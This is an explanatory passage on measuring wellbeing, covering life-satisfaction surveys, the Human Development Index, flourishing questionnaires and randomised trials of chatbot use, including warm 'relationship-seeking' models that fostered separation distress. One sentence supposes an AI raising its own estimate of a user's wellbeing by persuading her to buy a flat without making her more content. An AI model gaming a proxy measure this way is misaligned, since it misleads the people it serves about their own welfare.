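A correlation of 0.6 is too low for judging one person reliably but high enough for comparing large groups. If answers have a standard deviation of about 2 points, roughly what surveys in rich countries find, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3. Peter could easily have answered 3 or 5 instead of 4 if the interviewer had called a week later. But the difference between the averages of two random groups of 1,000 people each has a standard error of only about 0.09, so the befriending scheme's 0.3-point difference would be easy to detect.

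### Do the answers match anything else?

People's answers could be reliable but still wrong, and one way to check them is to ask others who know the person. *Autonomy support for the academic goal pursuit and subjective well-being of students* lists several studies in which such informants broadly agreed with what people reported about themselves, including a meta-analysis by Schneider and Schimmack that found an average correlation of about 0.42. This agreement is only moderate, as expected if friends see some of a person's life and guess the rest. The OECD tells statistics offices not to let one member of a household answer these questions for another.

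Researchers can also check satisfaction ratings against what people do next. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used long-running surveys from Germany, the UK and Australia. They tested whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year predicted whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the next. In nine of the twelve comparisons, the single satisfaction rating predicted the outcome better than income, employment, education, family size and similar facts combined.

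The margins were mostly small. For house moves in Germany, the satisfaction number accounted for 9.1 per cent of the variation and the other facts for 8.9 per cent, though for job changes in the UK the figures were 4.4 and 2.0 per cent. Each question also covered only one area of life, so the result is more direct evidence for putting numbers on feelings than for the question about life as a whole. Still, low ratings of a home or partner predicted leaving, which would not happen if people picked numbers at random.

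### People use the scale differently

Joan may give higher scores than Peter for the same level of satisfaction, in which case some of the gap between her 9 and his 4 is a difference in how they use numbers. Their answers may also depend on how the survey is conducted, since people give higher answers on average over the phone than face to face, and often lower ones online. Earlier questions also affect the answers, so the OECD recommends asking about life satisfaction near the start, well away from questions about money or health.

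Several methods partly correct for differences in how generously people score themselves. Comparing Joan's score with her own score from a year ago removes any generosity that stays constant. In a randomised trial, chance spreads generous and stingy markers evenly between the groups, so the difference between averages is sound unless the product changes how people answer. Affect balance helps with people who give high numbers to everything, because the excess appears in the averages for both positive and negative feelings and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

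Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same thing. Joan and Peter might both read about a retired teacher with a bad back and a good marriage. If Joan rates the teacher's life 8 and Peter rates it 5, differences in how they use the scale could explain most of the five-point gap between their ratings of their own lives. In 2023, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed adjustments based on common questions of this kind. The method assumes that people rate strangers' lives the way they rate their own, which may not be true.

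### When the answer drifts back

Suppose Joan's answer fell from 9 to 6 when her heart trouble began and was back at 9 two years later. She may have adapted, so that she feels as satisfied as before. Or her standards may have shifted, so that a 9 now means "very good for someone in my condition". Her answers would be the same in both cases, but if her standards shifted, her subjective wellbeing may not have recovered at all. If she adapted, it has recovered, though whether it should then count in full is the question about adaptive preferences again.

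Other measures can help distinguish adaptation from a change in how Joan uses the scale. If her diary shows as many pleasant hours as before her illness, adaptation is the more likely explanation. The OECD also suggests asking people how satisfied they were a year ago. If Joan said 6 last year and now remembers it as a 3, she may be using the scale differently, although she could also be misremembering.

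Adaptation is often incomplete. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated in 2008 that people who become disabled recover between 30 and 50 per cent of the life satisfaction they lose, depending on how severe the disability is. Richard Lucas and colleagues found in 2004 that people who lost their jobs tended not to return fully to their earlier level of life satisfaction, even after finding work again. Life satisfaction scores therefore reflect lasting misfortune, though they probably understate it for people whose standards have dropped.

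### Are the steps equal?

Answers to these questions are ordinal, which means they rank levels of satisfaction without showing how far apart the levels are. Averaging the answers treats every step on the scale as equal, but the step from 7 to 8 could be much bigger than the step from 3 to 4.

If everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 3 and half answer 8, the averages are 6 and 5.5, so the first town seems better off. But if an 8 stands for twice as much satisfaction as a 6, it should count as 12, which raises the second town's average to 7.5 and reverses the ranking. Nothing in the answers rules this out. The ranking is safe from such relabelling only if, for every number k on the scale, the share of people answering k or higher is at least as large in the first town as in the second, and for some k it is larger.

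Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang extended this objection in a 2019 paper, *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*. They pointed out that two people who both answer 6 can differ in how satisfied they are, and the data don't show this difference. The condition about shares is therefore not enough without an assumption about how feelings are spread within each answer. Bond and Lang showed that suitable rescalings could reverse nine well-known findings from happiness research.

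Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 that the rescalings needed to reverse the main findings are implausible, because they require people to use the scale very unevenly. In 2023, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer tried to infer how feelings are spread within each answer by timing people's responses. People tend to respond faster when their feelings fall clearly within one answer than when they are on the border between two. Liu and Netzer rejected the usual assumptions in some cases, but their results broadly supported the conventional conclusions.

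Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of people leaving a home or a job fell by roughly the same amount for each extra point of satisfaction, as one would expect if the steps between points on the scale were about equal. This does not prove that the steps are equal, because the chance of leaving might itself rise unevenly with unhappiness.

The OECD concludes from the debate that the data are meaningful for outcomes that policymakers care about. That seems right, but WELLBYs also require one person's step from 4 to 5 to be worth the same as another's from 9 to 10, and a measure can predict divorces well without meeting that requirement. It is reasonable to trust a finding that one group is more satisfied than another when the gap is large and appears all along the scale. A ranking of two policies that differ by a few WELLBYs deserves much less trust, especially if one helps people near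 the bottom of the scale and the other helps people near the top.

### Can software infer the answer?

An AI system might estimate Joan's life satisfaction from what it knows about her, without asking her. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tested how well this can work, using survey data on more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US. They trained their models on 80 per cent of the people and tested them on the rest. One model was an ordinary linear regression. The most accurate was gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

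They first used the standard variables, such as age, health, income, work and marital status, and then nearly every variable in the surveys, around 450 in Germany and the UK. They left out mental health and other questions about wellbeing because these overlap too much with the answers being predicted. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's answers that each model accounted for.

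| Variables and model | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard variables, linear regression | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Standard variables, gradient boosting | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| All variables, linear regression | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| All variables, gradient boosting | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Adding information improved predictions far more than using a more complex algorithm. The most useful variables concerned health, relationships, money and personality, much as earlier researchers had thought. Oparina and colleagues conclude that surveys like these can yield an R² of at most about 0.30. Because no model can predict noise, they take the retest correlation of 0.59, rather than 1, as the upper limit for any model, so the best models capture about half of what is predictable.

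An R² of 0.30 doesn't make predictions for an individual much more accurate. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a program that guessed the national average for everyone would typically be off by 2 points, and one with an R² of 0.30 would be off by about 1.7. It is easier to ask people directly. In the survey by Kapteyn and colleagues, a single life satisfaction question took people about twelve seconds. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.59, the first predicts the second with an R² of 0.59², or about 0.35, which is slightly better than a prediction from hundreds of other facts about them.

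A chatbot that has talked to Joan every day for a year has information about her that no survey records, so the limit of 0.30 may not apply to it. However, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that language models were more accurate in some countries than in others when they used facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries to estimate each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. A system that works well for people in its developers' country might therefore misjudge people elsewhere.

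Also, a factor that predicts satisfaction may not cause it. Homeowners are more satisfied on average, but a system that persuaded Joan to buy a flat might raise its own estimate of her wellbeing without making her any more content. Most people with a failing heart and no friends are less satisfied than average, so the model would probably underestimate Joan's satisfaction and predict a score well below 9.

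## How is objective wellbeing measured, and who chooses the list?

A cardiologist can measure how well Joan's heart pumps, and a neighbour can count her visitors. To combine such facts into a measure of her objective wellbeing, somebody has to decide which facts count and how far a gain in one makes up for a loss in another. A statistician who builds an index makes these decisions for Joan, whereas she makes them herself when she says how satisfied she is with her life.

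### What a person is able to do and be

Governments often judge living standards by income. Sen objected that people need different amounts of money to live equally well. Suppose Joan and a healthy neighbour have the same pension. Joan can do less with hers because she needs taxis to reach places her neighbour can walk to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes this as a difference in people's ability to convert resources into opportunities and achievements.

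Sen instead looks at what people are able to do and be. He uses "functionings" for the things a person actually does or is, such as seeing friends or being well nourished, and "capabilities" for their real opportunities to achieve them. A fasting man may eat as little as a starving man, but the fasting man could choose to eat.

A supporter of the capability approach can say that the hermit who understands friendship and wants none should be able to have friends, and leave the choice to him. But capabilities are harder to measure than functionings, because an opportunity that nobody takes up leaves little evidence. An interviewer who learns that Joan had no visitors last week still doesn't know whether she could have had some. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns notes that for small children, who can't yet make responsible choices, we often need to look at functionings directly.

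Sen doesn't specify which capabilities matter, but Nussbaum lists ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she derives the list from the requirements of human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each capability. Nussbaum (2014) defends the list partly by describing what happens to people who lack these capabilities. For example, she uses the damage that sexual violence does to women's lives to show why the law should protect bodily integrity.

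Sen declined to fix a list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, such as measuring poverty or defining human rights, and that public discussion should select and weigh the relevant ones for each purpose. He compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum, because it could not change as people's understanding improved. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, and he helped design the best-known index based on one, the Human Development Index.

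Leaving the list to public discussion isn't neutral either. In *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (2015), Jansson objects that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before any deliberation has approved it. This seems right, but it commits Sen to much less than a list of ten goods would. A bigger worry is that a local discussion may exclude the people who most need protection. Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage, might have had little say in a village meeting about what women need. Sen answers in *Human Rights and Capabilities* that impartial scrutiny can't stop at a nation's borders, so outsiders may criticise local decisions. Nussbaum's list would give Vasanti a claim to protection even if the discussion went against her.

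### Turning a list into a number

The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries by health, education and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which publishes it, regards each component as a proxy for capabilities. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. Statisticians first convert each indicator to a number between 0 and 1:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

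For life expectancy, the minimum is 20 years and the maximum is 85. Benin's life expectancy is 60.8 years, so its health index is (60.8 − 20) / (85 − 20), or 0.628. The education index is the average of two indices calculated the same way, one for adults' years of schooling and one for the years children can expect. For income, the minimum is $100 per person and the maximum is $75,000. UNDP takes logarithms first because an extra dollar does less for people who already have a lot, so each doubling of income adds about 0.10 to the index.

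The HDI is the geometric mean of the three indices, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for health, 0.8 for education and 0.3 for income:

geometric mean = (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3)^(1/3) = 0.216^(1/3) = 0.60

arithmetic mean = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.67

The geometric mean is lower because the scores are uneven. A country with 0.6 for everything would also get 0.60. The choice of mean determines how far one good can make up for another. If health rises from 0.9 to 1.0 while income falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the arithmetic mean stays at 0.67, but the geometric mean drops to 0.54. In general, where H is the HDI and xᵢ is one of the three indices,

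∂H/∂xᵢ = H / (3xᵢ)

so a small gain in income at 0.3 counts for three times as much as the same gain in health at 0.9. A zero in any component makes the whole index zero.

The geometric mean still allows some trade-offs, because doubling one index exactly makes up for halving another. Nussbaum's thresholds are stricter. If each good had a threshold of 0.5, this country would fall short on income however healthy its people were. UNDP is more lenient within education. It uses an arithmetic mean there, so children's expected schooling can fully make up for adults' lack of it. UNDP does this because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school. If it used a geometric mean for education too, Benin's HDI would be about 0.495 instead of 0.515.

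The formula also implies a rate of exchange between income and length of life. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy would raise the HDI by the same amount as an extra $355 of income per person. In a country with a life expectancy of 82 and an income of $60,000 per person, the figure is about $6,500. Both sums are roughly a tenth of income, but anyone who used the index to choose between projects would give up far less money to lengthen lives in Benin than in the richer country. A developer who made such an index the target of an AI system would build these rates into the system, perhaps without knowing them.

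The HDI uses national averages, so it can't show how a country's people share the goods. UNDP publishes a second version that reduces each component by

A = 1 − g/μ

where g is the geometric mean across people and μ is the arithmetic mean. If one person has $2,000 and another has $8,000, g is $4,000 and μ is $5,000, so A is 0.2 and income counts for 20 per cent less. Nepal's score falls from 0.622 to 0.437 on this version. Even so, UNDP can't tell whether the Nepalis who die young are the same ones who are poor and never went to school, because that would require data on all three from a single survey.

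### Measuring flourishing with a questionnaire

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele uses a broader list and asks individuals about it. He defines flourishing, roughly, as having all aspects of one's life go well, including the circumstances one lives in. His measure has five main domains: happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. He adds financial security as a means of keeping the others. *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), by VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, reports how more than 200,000 people in 22 countries answered two questions on each of the six. People answer from 0 to 10, and their flourishing score is the average of the twelve answers.

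| Domain | What the two questions ask about | Outside evidence a researcher could use |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Life satisfaction; how happy the person usually feels | Ratings by friends |
| Health | The person's rating of their physical and mental health | Medical records |
| Meaning | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose | Little or none |
| Character | Whether they always promote good; whether they can give up happiness now for more later | Donations, hours of volunteering |
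| Relationships | Whether they are content with their relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they want | Number of people who would help in an emergency |
| Financial security | How often they worry about monthly expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing | Savings, rent arrears |

Health, friendship and security are objective goods, but all twelve answers are self-reports, and many are about feelings. Joan is content without friends, so she could truthfully give 9 to both statements about relationships. An anxious person with large savings could score low on financial security. VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge that their findings mainly concern the subjective side of flourishing.

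The full questionnaire also asks about behaviour, such as whether people had volunteered, given to charity or helped a stranger in the past month. The answers don't always agree with those to more subjective questions about similar qualities. Adults who had suffered abuse as children were more likely to volunteer, give and help, but reported showing less love and care for others. How well they score for character therefore depends on which questions are included in the score.

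### Items, weights and standards

Anyone who builds an index of wellbeing has to choose which items to include, how much weight to give each, and whose standard to use. Changing any of these choices can change who ranks highest.

VanderWeele and colleagues calculated their scores with and without the two money questions. The table compares how some countries rank on these scores with how they rank by GDP per person, using the World Bank figures in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (2026), by Lomas, Koga and colleagues.

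| Country | Place by GDP per person | Flourishing without the money questions | Flourishing with the money questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Sweden | 3 | 18 | 13 |
| Japan | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Brazil | 14 | 9 | 15 |
| Indonesia | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 19 | 12 | 19 |

India ranks six places above Sweden on the ten-question version and six below it on the twelve-question version. Across all 22 countries, the rank correlation between GDP and flourishing is about −0.57 without the money questions and −0.34 with them. VanderWeele and colleagues warn against using the averages to rank countries, since translation, interview method and how people tend to answer all differ between countries. But these problems affect both versions, so they can't explain why adding the two money questions moves India down seven places.

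Weights matter just as much. Georgia and Brunei are close together in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025), in 57th and joint 60th place. Brunei is far richer and its people live slightly longer, but adults there have had 9.3 years of schooling on average, against 12.7 in Georgia. Their order depends on how one combines the same published figures:

| Method | Georgia | Brunei |
|---|---|---|
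| Income per person | $20,753 | $75,827 |
| HDI | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three indices | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Geometric mean with half the weight on income | 0.834 | 0.875 |

Georgia leads only on the HDI. Equal weights still reflect a judgement that income, schooling and health matter equally, at least on the scales UNDP has set.

Who scores higher on friendship can depend on whose standard is used. Joan scores higher than Peter if each rates their own contentment and Peter's rating is below her 9, but lower if a researcher counts the people each could call at night. UNDP also chooses a standard when it sets its ranges. Its maximum for expected schooling is 18 years, enough for a master's degree in most countries, while the years Peter spent learning carpentry in a workshop may not count at all.

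International indices apply one standard to everyone, and ScienceAlert points out that asking the same questions in every country can miss local ideas of flourishing. Zakaria Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, hopes that a United Nations expert group will help build consensus around "country-owned and universally applicable measures". It is difficult for measures to be both, because the totals become less useful for comparing countries as each country gains more freedom to choose its own list.

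### How closely do the two kinds of measure agree?

People with more of the goods on these lists tend to be more satisfied with their lives, but the relationship is only moderate. Lomas and colleagues found that life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.41 with self-rated physical health, 0.44 with contentment with relationships, and 0.35 with not worrying about monthly expenses. Self-rated health therefore accounts for about a sixth of the variation in life satisfaction (0.41 squared is 0.17). These figures may overstate the agreement between satisfaction and objective goods, because people who tend to give high ratings do so on both questions.

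At some ages, physical health declines while life satisfaction rises. In the Global Flourishing Study, older people generally rated their physical health lower and reported more pain and limitations. Yet average life satisfaction was lowest among people in their forties and highest among those over 80. Joan's contentment despite her failing heart is therefore less strange than it looks, although contented old people may be more likely to take part in surveys.

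Self-rated health can also be a poor guide to actual health. Of the 22 countries, Indonesia had the highest average rating for physical health and Japan had the lowest, but people in Japan live more than ten years longer on average. The Japanese don't seem to be reporting more suffering, since pain was one of the measures on which Japan did best. They may expect better health, or be more reluctant to call anything excellent. VanderWeele and colleagues doubt that a habit of choosing middling numbers fully explains Japan's low scores across the survey, because Japan also scored low on questions with only two possible answers.

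The evidence on national income is less consistent. Lomas and colleagues found almost no correlation between GDP per person and life satisfaction in the same 22 countries. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) found a strong correlation in 33 European countries, using surveys from 2006 to 2023.

| Countries | Measure | Correlation with GDP per person |
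|---|---|---|
| 22 in the Global Flourishing Study | Cantril ladder | 0.58 |
| | Life satisfaction | 0.05 |
| | Usual happiness | −0.08 |
| 33 in Europe | Life satisfaction | 0.75 |
| | Feelings over the past week | 0.85 |
| Gallup's worldwide polls, 2005–2011 | Life satisfaction | 0.78 |
| | Positive feelings | 0.29 |

The figure of 0.05 is very uncertain because it comes from only 22 countries, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.38 to 0.46. The European researchers' use of the logarithm of GDP doesn't explain the gap, because taking logarithms leaves the order of countries unchanged, and Lomas and colleagues got 0.04 when they correlated the countries' ranks. The choice of countries probably matters more. Indonesia and Mexico are much poorer than Japan and much more satisfied, and a study confined to Europe includes none of the three. The larger samples are better evidence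 that people in richer countries tend to be more satisfied, but the relationship may not be equally strong everywhere.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Sweden ranks second on the Cantril ladder but in the middle on life satisfaction, while Indonesia ranks fifth on the ladder and first on life satisfaction. Lomas and colleagues cite research suggesting that the image of a ladder makes people think of power, achievement and success. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* reports that life satisfaction had the higher average correlation with the other flourishing questions in all 22 countries. The ladder did best on questions about money, which made up 15 of the 25 individual comparisons where it had the higher correlation.

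Fors Connolly and colleagues also followed countries over time. When a country's GDP per person was 10 per cent higher, life satisfaction was about 0.12 points higher and emotional wellbeing about 0.09, both on scales from 0 to 10. The link between GDP and life satisfaction disappeared once they accounted for whether people felt their household income was adequate. Since the data are observational, they can't show that growth caused the improvement, but they fit the idea that money raises satisfaction largely by making people feel they have enough.

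People in richer countries tend to report less meaning in their lives. VanderWeele and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that economic growth destroys meaning. They think declining religious observance may explain much of the divergence between material wellbeing and goods such as meaning and relationships.

All the Global Flourishing Study results above come from its first wave, which interviewed each person once. *Cohort update* describes a completed second wave and the addition of mainland China. The Human Flourishing Program (2026), the Harvard group behind the study, had made data from both waves available by May 2026. With repeated interviews, researchers can test whether people whose health gets worse also become less satisfied, which they can't learn by comparing Indonesia with Japan.

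## Does using AI make people feel better about their lives?

Repeated interviews can show that people who started using a chatbot became happier, but something else may have caused both changes. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning people to conditions by chance, so the groups start out alike on average and researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition.

The meaning of the difference depends on what the comparison group did. Suppose Peter talks to a chatbot for ten minutes every evening. Researchers could compare him with people who talk to a less friendly chatbot, people who play word games, or people on a waiting list. He might do better than the people with the less friendly chatbot but no better than those playing word games. Many of the trials so far compare one way of using AI with another, and none of the trials described below followed people for more than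 about two months.

### Minutes after a conversation

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) covered the shortest period. In the study, 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4, on topics such as gratitude, guilt or a time they had felt very low. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics, spending about a minute on each. After every conversation or entry, people rated their current happiness from 0 to 100.

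On nine of the twelve topics, people were happier after using the chatbot than after journaling. The chatbot's advantage was about 6.8 points larger on unpleasant topics than on pleasant ones (standard error about 1.6).

To explain this, Heffner and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90 per cent of cases, and on unpleasant topics the users' own messages grew more positive as the conversation went on. Changes in a user's tone predicted their happiness afterwards:

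predicted change in happiness = 2.20d₁ + 0.55d₂ + 0.97d₃

Here d₁ is how far the first message is above or below a neutral 5, and d₂ and d₃ are how far the middle and last messages are above or below the first. Suppose Joan writes about friends she has lost, and her first, middle and last messages score 2, 5 and 7. If the weights are points of happiness per point of tone, the prediction is 2.20 × (−3) + 0.55 × 3 + 0.97 × 5, or about −0.1. If she had written only the first message, as in a journal, the prediction would be −6.6.

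The formula doesn't show that the chatbot's cheerfulness made people feel better, because people who are feeling better also write more cheerfully. There is some evidence that the replies mattered, since users' first messages, written before the chatbot had answered, were about as long and as gloomy as the journal entries. But the chatbot users had five minutes, rather than one, for a painful memory to fade before they rated their happiness.

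The two groups weren't clearly comparable either. Heffner and colleagues describe assigning topics at random, but don't describe randomly assigning people to the chatbot or the journal. The chatbot users were on average 45 years old and 43 per cent were women, while the journal writers were 37 and 62 per cent were women. The chatbot's greater advantage on unpleasant topics remained after adjusting for age, gender, education and depression. A short conversation with a chatbot probably leaves people happier than a minute of writing about something painful, but a five-minute phone call with a friend might help as much or more.

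### The rest of the week

Julian De Freitas, who studies people's relationships with AI at Harvard Business School, discussed his research in *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the Harvard Thinking podcast. Over a week, people consistently felt less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot than they had before, but they did not start the next day any less lonely. The loneliest people benefited most.

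Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, said on the same programme that this pattern "suggests addictive technology". That conclusion seems hasty, because the good mood from dinner with a friend also wears off by morning, and a hedonist would count an hour's relief every evening as a benefit. It would be more worrying if people came to want the conversations more while enjoying them less, but testing for that would take longer than a week.

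In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They were randomly assigned a chatbot that had no information about them, one that had access to their earlier conversations, or one that had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session. Compared with the unpersonalised version, neither kind of personalisation changed how close they felt or how confident they were in their own abilities. The difference in confidence was −0.05 with memory (standard error 0.04) and almost exactly zero with the questionnaire.

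This trial mainly measured attitudes to the chatbot and to sharing information with it, so it gives little evidence about how people felt about their lives. After five days of asking a chatbot for advice, participants with the unpersonalised version or the version with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

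### Two to three weeks after taking advice

If a chatbot persuades Peter to apply for a better job, he could benefit long after he has stopped enjoying the conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether advice has such lasting effects. In the study, 2,302 UK adults each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, then talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then a widely used model. Most were randomly assigned to get advice on their topic, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95 per cent came back two to three weeks later.

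Of the people who had received personal advice, 75.6 per cent said they had followed it. They reported following consequential or hard-to-reverse advice about as often as trivial advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and other aspects of wellbeing into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to each group's starting score (95 per cent interval −0.15 to −0.03). This is unsurprising, since most people would rather talk about hobbies than personal problems. At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04).

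This does not show that talking to a chatbot has no effect on wellbeing, because the control group also talked to a chatbot. Let A be the effect of the advice conversation compared with no conversation at all, and H the effect of the hobby conversation. The trial estimates only the difference:

A − H ≈ −0.02

This is consistent with both effects being zero or both being large, whether good or bad. The chatbot also gave the hobby group suggestions, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed some. At the follow-up, scores in both groups were roughly back to their starting level. That makes a large lasting effect less likely, but nobody knows how the scores would have changed over those weeks without a chatbot.

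People who followed the personal advice improved more by the follow-up than people who didn't, with a difference of 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15). In the hobby group, the difference was 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28). Luettgau and colleagues did not control who followed advice, and people who act on a suggestion may already have been ready to make a change.

Wellbeing at the follow-up was slightly higher when GPT-4o had personal information about the user than when it did not (by 0.05, 0.01 to 0.08), but it was still no higher than in the hobby group.

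An average could hide harm to a few people if others benefit. Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted the people whose depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse, and found that they made up about 6 to 8 per cent of participants in every condition. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies and studied the general population, so the trial provides little evidence about people in crisis who use an unfiltered chatbot for hours.

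### Three or four weeks of regular use

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with a control group that played word games for at least ten minutes a day instead of using AI. Over three weeks, both groups did their activity on about 6.6 days out of seven. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect of the activity on their relationships.

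The chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with others, averaging 1.95 versus 1.46 after one week and 1.94 versus 1.49 after two. That desire might lead Joan to ring a neighbour, or it might just make her evenings alone harder to bear.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked how the chatbot's manner affects people. They call a model "relationship-seeking" if it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and acts as if it were invested in them. To control this, they used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, which are the values it computes while processing text:

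h′ = h + λv

Here h denotes the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = +1 the model was at its warmest, and at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Steering let the researchers change the model's manner in small steps, and users could not easily get it to drop that manner.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model, a version of Llama-3.1-70B, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the study. The researchers also randomised whether participants talked about personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

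After a conversation, people who used the warmer models felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people who used the colder ones (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). This gap shrank over the month. Mood after a conversation fell by about 0.12 points per session with the warmer models and by 0.04 with the colder ones, though the smaller decline could have been chance. If both declines were steady, the gap went from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

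Kirk and colleagues also combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, including the WHO-5, into a measure of emotional health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, did not differ clearly either (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10).

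A model could improve mood after every conversation and still leave emotional health unchanged. If a lift of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale lasts an hour, it raises the average over sixteen waking hours by only 2.5 / 16, or about 0.16 points. A questionnaire about the past two weeks is unlikely to detect a change that small. To have a larger effect, the lifts would have to be bigger, last longer or change what people do with the rest of their day.

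### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek or continue it. They usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as when a gambler no longer enjoys slot machines but can't stay away from them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when conversations ended, which they call separation distress. They also asked about related feelings and plans.

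| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm models minus cold models | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 (5.4 to 9.5) | The gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| How well the model seemed to understand the person | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 points a week on average, and faster with warm models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warm models |
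| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 (3.2 to 8.5) | Compared at the end of the month |

The warm models lost much of their initial appeal, but people became sadder to part from them. People found the colder models more engaging as the month went on.

Not everyone followed the average. Kirk and colleagues found that liking and wanting the model rose together in 45 per cent of people and fell together in 18 per cent. Another 14 per cent liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They estimate that giving people a warm model instead of a cold one increased the share showing this pattern by about 4 percentage points, or one more person in every 23. They estimate that a warm model combined with personal conversations, compared with neither, increased it by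 about 9 points, or one in 11.

"Dependency" may be too strong a word. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model, and people are often sad at the end of a holiday without being dependent on it. In a good marriage, excitement also fades while parting becomes harder. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a deepening relationship should feel better understood, whereas participants felt less understood each week. This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on self-reports over a single month.

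In a behavioural test, people could also take extra time at the end to say goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. The rate did not differ on average between warm and cold models, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest one too. Of those people, 16 per cent felt worse afterwards.

Liking and wanting both peaked at a moderate dose of about λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, so that year's commercial products were not far from the dose with the largest effects.

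### What people talk about and how much

People assigned to personal conversations liked the model more at first than those assigned to politics did, but they ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 standard deviations, from −0.11 to −0.01). To see whether the personal conversations had done harm or the political ones had helped, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had a single conversation and answered the same questionnaires a month later. People who had talked about personal matters all month were no worse off than this comparison group, while people who had talked about politics were somewhat better off.

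This suggests a missed benefit, but the finding needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and it isn't obvious why discussing government policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health. The people who had a single conversation could also use other chatbots during the month, so comparing against them doesn't show what life without AI would have been like. In the four-week trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

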